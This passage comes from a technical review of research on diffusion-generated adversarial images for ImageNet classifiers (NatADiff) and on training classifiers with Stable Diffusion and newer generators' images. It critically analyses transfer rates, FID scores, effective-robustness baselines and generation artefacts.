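Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per setting and tested nine ImageNet classifiers on them. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got wrong when the team used ResNet-50 to steer generation. "Gradient only" is the team's own run of AdvDiff-style guidance on Stable Diffusion.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | Swin-B | ViT-H | Average without ResNet-50 |
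|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Photographs altered by PGD | 99.4 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| Gradient only, random wrong class | 99.6 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 31.4 |
| Gradient only, similar wrong class | 99.9 | 44.3 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 38.9 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 56.5 | 49.0 | 36.8 | 51.8 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3 | 72.1 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 64.3 |

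The PGD images hardly affect any network except ResNet-50, but NatADiff's images cause errors in all nine, including two trained to resist pixel changes.

However, the baseline in the first row consists of photographs. The table has no row for pictures that Stable Diffusion made from the same class names without steering, and classifiers get many of those wrong too. In *CNS-Bench*, ResNet-50 misclassified 32% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.0 made from plain class names. A small test by Collins and colleagues suggests a similar error rate. With weak steering (s = 20), ResNet-50 misclassified 38% of 50 pictures, and the other eight classifiers averaged 33%, even though the steering targeted only ResNet-50.

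If the other classifiers would have misclassified about a third of images generated without steering, then steering with a random wrong class raised their error rate by only about 20 percentage points. The gradient-only method with a random wrong class may not have raised it.

An experiment with DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then denoises it, supports this estimate. This should remove faint patterns and leave the visible content largely intact. Using a random wrong class in both cases, DiffPure cut ResNet-50's errors from 99.6% to 35.0% on the gradient-only pictures and from 96.9% to 56.3% on NatADiff's. The remaining difference is again about 20 points. NatADiff therefore seems to change something visible that affects several classifiers, but its effect is much smaller than the headline figures.

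### Image quality

The paper measures image quality mainly by FID and the Inception score, and neither suits this purpose well. The unaltered photographs have an FID of 58.0 from ImageNet's validation set, worse than the 51.4 for NatADiff's pictures when the wrong class is similar to the true one. Real photographs should score near zero, so sample size and the choice of photographs must account for much of these figures. The Inception score falls when a classifier is unsure, and the attack is partly meant to make it unsure. Dai and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own results.

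NatADiff's images steered towards a random wrong class do worse on both measures than those steered towards a similar one (an FID of 66.5 and an Inception score of 26.0, against 51.4 and 43.2). This is plausible, since a dog that resembles another breed is easier to generate than a tiger that resembles toilet paper. The worst images came from steering ViT-H, a large transformer, towards random classes. They had obvious artefacts, which the paper acknowledges inflated the success rate. A ruined image counts as a success if the classifier's answer differs from the prompted class.

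### Do people still see the tiger?

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 pictures each and asked whether each picture contained the correct class, the wrong class or neither. The pictures came from ResNet-50 steering with both kinds of wrong class. People chose the correct class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Dai and colleagues had made a similar check, but only on handwritten digits. People judged that 102 of those 1,000 images showed a different digit from the intended one.

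The 9% of out-of-class judgements can't explain the success rates. Even if all of those pictures were counted among the errors, removing them would lower the other classifiers' average for random wrong classes only from 51.8% to about 47%.

But the study covered only 148 classes that the team considered easy to recognise, so the share could be higher across all 1,000. People also chose from named answers and apparently had no option for "both". Someone shown a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper would probably answer "tiger", and the picture would pass even though it also contains toilet paper.

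### Elements of the wrong class

A proposed explanation for the errors is that classifiers use spurious correlations as shortcuts. Different networks learn the same shortcuts because their training data contain the same associations, so a picture that triggers one network's shortcut often triggers another's.

They illustrate this with three photographs from ImageNet-A, using heat maps to show which regions most affect ResNet-50's score for the wrong class. ResNet-50 labelled a school bus beside snowbanks "snowplow", a snail with a dark shadow "cockroach", and a power switch "pay phone". The snowbanks are a contextual cue like those in the experiments on descriptions that cause errors, whereas the snail and the switch have shapes that resemble the wrong class.

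NatADiff deliberately adds such elements through its two-class prompt, so the prompt's effect partly tests the explanation. Raising μ from 0 to 0.2 increased the other classifiers' average error rate from 46.7% to 51.8%. The transformed copies had a larger effect, and without them the average was 42.4%. Both the prompt and the copies are meant to put more of the wrong class into the visible picture, and both raised the error rate, as expected. However, nobody marked which pictures contained a recognisable element of the wrong class, or removed that element to see whether the label changed.

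The claim that these pictures resemble natural errors is based on their FID from ImageNet-A. With a random wrong class, the FID was 77.3 for NatADiff and 92.4 for the gradient-only method. But it was 78.9 with μ at zero, so the two-class prompt added almost nothing to the resemblance. With a similar wrong class, the FID was 95.9, slightly worse than the 94.7 for ordinary photographs, yet those pictures transferred best.

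Classifiers' errors on ImageNet-A also have other explanations. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports that the dataset's makers blame a mixture of causes, including reliance on texture or colour and sensitivity to image distortions. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues emphasise large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. They found that networks trained to locate objects did much better on ImageNet-A than the classifiers they were built from. Shared elements may well cause some natural errors, but NatADiff can't show how many, because it was designed to produce errors caused by shared elements.

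### When the wrong class takes over

A higher μ puts more of the wrong class into the picture. At high settings, some images showed both objects side by side, and others showed only the wrong one, in which case the classifier's answer is correct.

The automatic scores don't reveal this problem, because a clear picture of the wrong object, such as toilet paper, does well on all of them. As μ increased from 0 to 0.5, the other classifiers' average error rate rose from 46.7% to 65.9%, while the Inception score and the FID from ImageNet's photographs both improved. The authors therefore chose 0.2 after looking at the pictures, and report that this setting avoided both faults. Their user study still found the wrong class in 7% of cases.

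The attack transfers best when the program picks a wrong class similar to the right one, but the result may then be one dog breed mistaken for another, which the authors concede makes the attack look less serious. Ordinary pixel attacks also tend to cause confusion between similar classes. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) found that when no wrong class is specified, altered pictures from some groups of classes are mostly misclassified as another class in the same group.

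A slight change to a terrier's coat can also make the original label doubtful, and few people would notice. The class name most similar to "sunglass" is probably "sunglasses", and that answer would count as a successful attack. The paper doesn't report what share of its successful attacks are like these.

### Decision boundaries and error rates

A classifier's decision boundary separates the pictures it assigns to one class from those it assigns to another. In terms of the features h from the first section, the boundary between "tiger" (t) and "toilet paper" (p) is where the two scores are equal:

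[w(p) − w(t)]·h + b(p) − b(t) = 0

The decision boundary is flat in feature space but can be very irregular in the space of pictures. PGD shows that it often lies within a few brightness levels of a normal photograph. Successful NatADiff pictures show that it also separates some pictures that people would call a tiger from others. When several classifiers misclassify the same valid picture, their boundaries are misplaced in similar ways.

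Collins and colleagues plotted ResNet-50's features for 12 pairs of classes, and the generated pictures formed clusters between the real photographs of the two classes. This fits their account but is weak evidence for it, because ResNet-50 was also used to guide the pictures across its own decision boundary, and two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances.

The pictures don't show how much of a class lies on the wrong side, because steering changes which pictures the generator produces. In an idealised version, it draws a picture x with probability proportional to

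p(x | y) · p(wrong class | x)^s

The first factor is how often the plain prompt produces x, and the second gives more weight to pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 on 1% of plain tiger pictures and 0.001 on the rest, so its error rate on plain pictures is 1%. With s = 1, misclassified pictures make up 0.009/(0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90%, of the steered set. With s = 2, they make up more than 99.9%. For a classifier with a tenth of the errors, the misclassified share would also approach 100% if the steering were strong enough.

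The team's tests with 50 pictures per setting show the same effect. ResNet-50's error rate was 38% at s = 20, 62% at 50, 86% at 100 and 96% at 200, although the network never changed. The main run started at s = 50 and reached 96.9%, probably because the program kept retrying with stronger steering until the network made the intended error.

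## Training on generated images and testing on photographs

The accuracies reported so far all come from classifiers trained on photographs. Researchers can also reverse the test by training a new network only on generated images and measuring how accurately it classifies photographs. If the generated images matched ImageNet's photographs in content, labelling and variety, this network would do as well as one trained on the photographs. The shortfall in accuracy therefore measures how much the two sets differ.

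However, a large shortfall can occur even when the individual images are easy to recognise, because low variety hurts a training set much more than a test set. For example, if a generator drew flawless violins but always showed them lying on a plain table, a pretrained classifier might get them all right, but a network trained on those images might not recognise a violin under someone's chin.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) reports that classifiers transferred better from real images to generated ones than the reverse, using two older generators, LSGM and StyleGAN-XL. A classifier trained on real images scored 96.3% on real test images, 93.5% on LSGM's images and 98.7% on StyleGAN-XL's. Classifiers trained on generated images lost a lot of accuracy on real ones. The paper attributes this loss to the generators mostly producing the common forms of each class and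 leaving out the rarer ones.

### Stable Diffusion images as training data

Bansal and Grover trained five kinds of network on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images, made with the same 80 caption templates as their generated validation set. These networks averaged about 30% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs. The table gives the results for one of them, ResNeXt-50, in percent. "Fine-tuned" means the team first trained Stable Diffusion further on ImageNet's photographs and class names.

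| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 | 68.5 | 40.6 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 | 26.2 | 19.4 |
| Generated, fine-tuned | 38.1 | 9.4 | 18.4 | 28.0 | 16.7 |
| Photographs and generated | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 39.4 |
| Photographs and generated, fine-tuned | 78.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 | 66.0 | 37.5 |

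Adding the generated images to the photographs did not change accuracy on ImageNet but raised accuracy on sketches and renditions by about 15 points. On ObjectNet, the average gain across the five networks was only about 1 point, and ResNeXt-50 lost a point.

Much of the gain on sketches comes from prompts for renditions. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, networks trained on photographs alone scored 28.6% on sketches. The score rose to 35.7% with added images from the single template "a photo of a [class]", to 46.3% with images from "a rendition of a [class]" instead, and to 48.4% with images from all 80 templates. DeepAugment, which distorts photographs and doesn't use a text-to-image model, reached 45.2%.

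Misread class names and unwanted styles seem to explain only a small part of the 46-point shortfall. Fine-tuning on ImageNet should have made Stable Diffusion generate birds for "kite" and make most images look like photographs, yet it raised ResNeXt-50's accuracy on ImageNet by less than 6 points. This isn't conclusive, because Bansal and Grover made just one pass through ImageNet, and the fine-tuned generator may also have produced less varied images. They note that another group reached 67% with a fine-tuned version of Imagen, and they attribute the difference to the quality of the original generator.

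### Effective robustness with an impossible baseline

Bansal and Grover report effective robustness of 37.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 45.3 on ImageNet-R, 9.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 49.9 on ObjectNet for the networks trained only on generated images. The networks trained on both generated images and photographs had 14.9, 16.7, 0.5 and 2.3 on the same datasets. It seems odd that the networks trained only on generated images are the most robust, since they misclassify two-thirds of ImageNet.

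The cause is the baseline that effective robustness subtracts, the accuracy predicted from a network's ImageNet score. ResNeXt-50 scored 19.4% on ObjectNet after training on generated images. If the other four networks did about as well, the predicted accuracy must have been

19.4 − 49.9 ≈ −30%

The same subtraction gives predicted accuracies of about −16% for ImageNet-Sketch and −8% for ImageNet-R. These impossible values arise because Bansal and Grover fitted a straight line to standard classifiers, which score far higher on ImageNet, and extended it down to an ImageNet accuracy of about 30%.

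A line on the logit scale can't predict an accuracy below zero. As a rough illustration, one can draw such a line with a slope of 1 through the results of the ResNeXt-50 trained on photographs. For a classifier with 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the line predicts about 4% on sketches and 8% on ObjectNet. The network trained on generated images then has an effective robustness of about 17 points on sketches and 11 on ObjectNet, much less than reported but still positive.

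Some of this remaining advantage is real, since the network scored almost as well on sketches as the one trained on photographs. But effective robustness uses ImageNet as the ordinary test set, and ImageNet is a shifted set for a network that has never trained on a photograph. The network's low score on ImageNet lowers the scores expected of it on the other test sets. Its high effective robustness therefore mainly means that it does poorly on every test set, with no particular advantage on ImageNet.

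### Replacing ImageNet's photographs

In *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?*, Hataya, Bao and Arai (2022) asked what happens when generated images from the web get into future training sets. They made 1,400 Stable Diffusion images per ImageNet class with prompts such as "A photo of African elephant" and replaced part of ImageNet's training set with them.

As a control, they replaced the same share with photographs from WebVision, which was collected by searching Google and Flickr for ImageNet's class names. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs, in percent.

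| Share of ImageNet replaced | By generated images | By WebVision photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| 20% | 74.5 | 75.1 |
| 40% | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| 80% | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| 95% | 52.1 | 61.4 |
| 100% | 15.7 | 61.3 |

WebVision's photographs also came from searches for class names, and nobody checked them as workers had checked ImageNet's. But a network trained on them alone scored 61.3%, while one trained on generated images scored 15.7%. Ambiguous names and the lack of human selection are therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall, unless class names produce images of the wrong thing far more often in Stable Diffusion than in a web search.

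The network trained only on generated images misclassified photographs of certain classes almost every time, including the titi, a South American monkey. "Titi" is also a name for people, plants and places, and the images generated for that class showed a mixture of things.

Generated images can improve accuracy when photographs are scarce. ResNet-50 scored 44.7% when trained on only 5% of ImageNet's photographs, and filling the other 95% with generated images raised this to 52.1%. When Hataya and colleagues added generated images to the full set of photographs, accuracy stayed within a point of 75.7%. So the losses in the table come mostly from removing photographs rather than from adding generated images.

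The two teams used generated images differently, which may explain why their results on ImageNet-R seem to conflict. Bansal and Grover added generated images to the photographs, many of them in styles that ImageNet-R contains, and their networks gained about 15 points. Hataya and colleagues replaced photographs with generated images that were meant to look like photographs, and their ResNet-50 fell from 36.7% to 30.0% when generated images made up 80% of its training set. When they used WebVision's images in the same way, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose to 40.0%.

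Hataya and colleagues measured the variety of each training set by comparing it with ImageNet's validation photographs in the feature space of Inception v3. Precision is the share of training images that lie close to the validation photographs, and recall is the share of validation photographs that lie close to the training images. ImageNet's own training photographs had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.79. The generated images had a higher precision, 0.84, but a recall of only 0.34. Most of them resembled ImageNet photographs, but about two thirds of the validation photographs had no generated image close to them.

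More elaborate prompts, such as "HDR picture of grand piano outside", raised recall to 0.45 but raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 15.7% to 18.6%. This is well below Bansal and Grover's 30%, so the number of different prompts probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The teams may have used different lists of class names or different guidance weights.

### Newer generators, worse training data

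Both studies used early versions of Stable Diffusion. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen generators and found that classifiers trained on images from newer ones did worse on photographs. With each generator, they made 500 images per class for 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on those 100,000 images, and tested it on ImageNet's validation photographs of the same classes. They used a low guidance weight, which should favour variety, and shrank all the images to 256 pixels across.

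A network trained on 100,000 photographs scored 73.0%. Networks trained on images generated from bare class names scored 45.5% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% with FLUX.1-dev (2024) and 9.9% with Qwen-Image (2025). Networks trained to locate objects also did worse with FLUX.1-dev's images than with Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

Over the same period, as described earlier, generated images became easier for a network trained on photographs to classify. The team's measurements suggest that individual images became clearer while the set as a whole became less representative. The team used CLIP features to compute density and coverage, two measures related to precision and recall. Density counts how many generated images fall in the neighbourhoods of real photographs, and coverage is the share of real photographs with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Many of the generators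 that made poor training data had high density and low coverage, which means their images clustered around a few typical views.

The generators that scored best on standard prompt-following benchmarks also tended to produce the worst training data when prompted with class names. A prompt that just names an object doesn't specify the setting, angle or lighting. Older models varied these more or less at random, whereas newer ones tend to repeat the same attractive composition.

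If so, prompts that specify the missing details should help. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, and used the descriptions as prompts. Coverage rose, and the newer generators' images became much better training data, though still worse than photographs. This supports the team's explanation, but some of the improvement may have come from the descriptions clarifying ambiguous class names. The 200 classes include "crane", "drumstick" and "nail", and a description that mentions a building site leaves little doubt that the crane is a machine. Ambiguous names can't explain the decline, because every generator received the same names, and misreading a few dozen classes wouldn't lower the score to 9.9%.

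This is a best case because the descriptions came from the photographs that the generated images were supposed to replace. Someone without the photographs would have to invent equally varied descriptions.

The team also looked for faults in the images' textures. They trained networks on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. They also trained BagNet, a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so must rely on texture. The shortfall relative to photographs was smaller with depth maps and larger with BagNet. When the team filtered the images, the shortfall was also larger for fine detail than for coarse structure.

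Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the generated textures are deficient, and they are probably right. Low variety could produce a similar result, since a network trained only on patches of blurred background would not have learned to recognize patches of real grass or brick. But the detailed captions, which describe the background, should then have helped BagNet considerably, and they hardly did.

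### Detectable traces

Any faulty fine detail in generated images may also cause pretrained classifiers to mislabel them. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the traces that detectors have used, such as irregular frequencies or patterns left by the step that enlarges the compressed grid. Many recent detectors instead pass an image through a diffusion model and measure how much it changes. Images from such a model usually change less than photographs, because the model can already produce them. Resizing and compression weaken the traces, according to Qi and colleagues, and ImageNet classifiers normally receive resized images.

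A network can still easily learn to tell photographs from generated images, even when the generators are recent. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) took all the training photographs of eight ImageNet classes (four big cats and four bears), had a language model describe each photograph, and generated images from the descriptions with FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. A network trained to separate the photographs from the generated images was almost always right.

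They then used this difference to build a deliberately perverse classifier for a task with two classes, 0 and 1. If y(x) is the correct class of image x, the classifier should return

h(x) = y(x) for a generated image

h(x) = 1 − y(x) for a photograph

A network was trained on generated images with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. In the most extreme case, it was wrong on only 0.5% of generated test images but on 99.25% of photographs. To do this, it had to tell the two kinds of image apart about 99% of the time.

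This shows that a network can make its answer depend on whether an image is generated, but not that ordinary classifiers do so. Odunlami and colleagues say that such a network would almost certainly never arise in normal training. When they trained 90 network designs on generated images alone, the designs that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on photographs, a strong correlation with an r² of up to 0.92. Some correlation is expected, because the designs included some very simple ones that would do badly on any images. But if networks generally relied on traces that photographs lack, their errors on generated images would be a poor predictor of their errors on photographs.

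Successful detection also doesn't prove that the differences are in the pixels. A detector could use composition, or the JPEG compression of ImageNet's files if the generated images were saved differently. A trace can also make detection easy without affecting recognition. If every generated image had a faint watermark in one corner, a detector could easily identify them, but the watermark wouldn't help a classifier recognize a bear.

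### Adding the traces to photographs

A better test is to add the traces to photographs and see whether recognition suffers. Adamkiewicz and colleagues did this by passing their 100,000 training photographs through three generators' autoencoders, which compress and restore a picture. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set of copies and tested each network on unaltered photographs. The columns for fine detail and coarse structure give results for networks trained and tested on filtered images. All figures are percentages.

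| Training photographs | Ordinary images | Fine detail only | Coarse structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
| Through FLUX.1's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

The autoencoders clearly damage fine detail, lowering accuracy by about 14 points when a network has only that detail to use. But with ordinary images, accuracy drops by only 2 to 3 points. Training on images that FLUX.1-dev generated from class names lowered accuracy by 54 points, so its autoencoder can explain very little of that drop. The autoencoders of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 also do about equal damage, although training on the two generators' images gives accuracies 26 points apart.

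In this experiment, networks learn from images with reconstruction traces and are tested on images without them, and accuracy hardly changes. Misclassified generated images involve the reverse case, where a classifier trained on images without traces is tested on images with them. Prabhu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changes in that case either when they tested unedited reconstructions, so traces from reconstruction do little harm in either direction.

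However, reconstruction may not reproduce every kind of trace that image generation leaves. The autoencoder starts from a real photograph, so the fur in its copy is largely what the camera recorded. In a generated image, the denoising network has to produce the fur from scratch and may make errors that an autoencoder would not.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning a CLIP model on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images with fine-tuning it on real photographs from LAION-2B, the collection Stable Diffusion was trained on. Fine-tuning on photographs worked at least as well in every task. For recognising types of aircraft, 139,000 generated images raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of photographs raised it to 82.7%.

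To find out why, Geng and colleagues added the generator's artefacts to real images at increasing strength. ImageNet accuracy barely fell until the strength reached 0.5, but accuracy on aircraft fell at any strength. This makes sense because a small distortion can erase what may be the only difference between two models of airliner, such as the number of windows or the shape of an engine, while a bear with slightly wrong fur is still recognisable.

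Another experiment by Hataya and colleagues also suggests that the pixels aren't the main problem. They trained a vision transformer without labels, by hiding three-quarters of each picture and having the network fill in the rest, and then trained only a final linear layer to classify images. Accuracy on ImageNet was 43.9% when the first stage used ImageNet's photographs and 38.8% when it used only generated images. That is a gap of 5 points, compared with 60 for the ResNet-50 trained with labels. The gap is probably smaller partly because accuracy was low even with photographs, but badly corrupted pixels should have harmed this training too, since the network learns from pixels alone.

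These traces therefore probably cause few errors on ordinary ImageNet classes. They could matter more for closely related classes, such as the many terrier breeds, because telling those apart is more like the aircraft task than like telling a bear from a piano. Separate scores for those classes in the reconstruction experiments would help settle this, since an average over all classes could hide a drop in scores on only the dog breeds.
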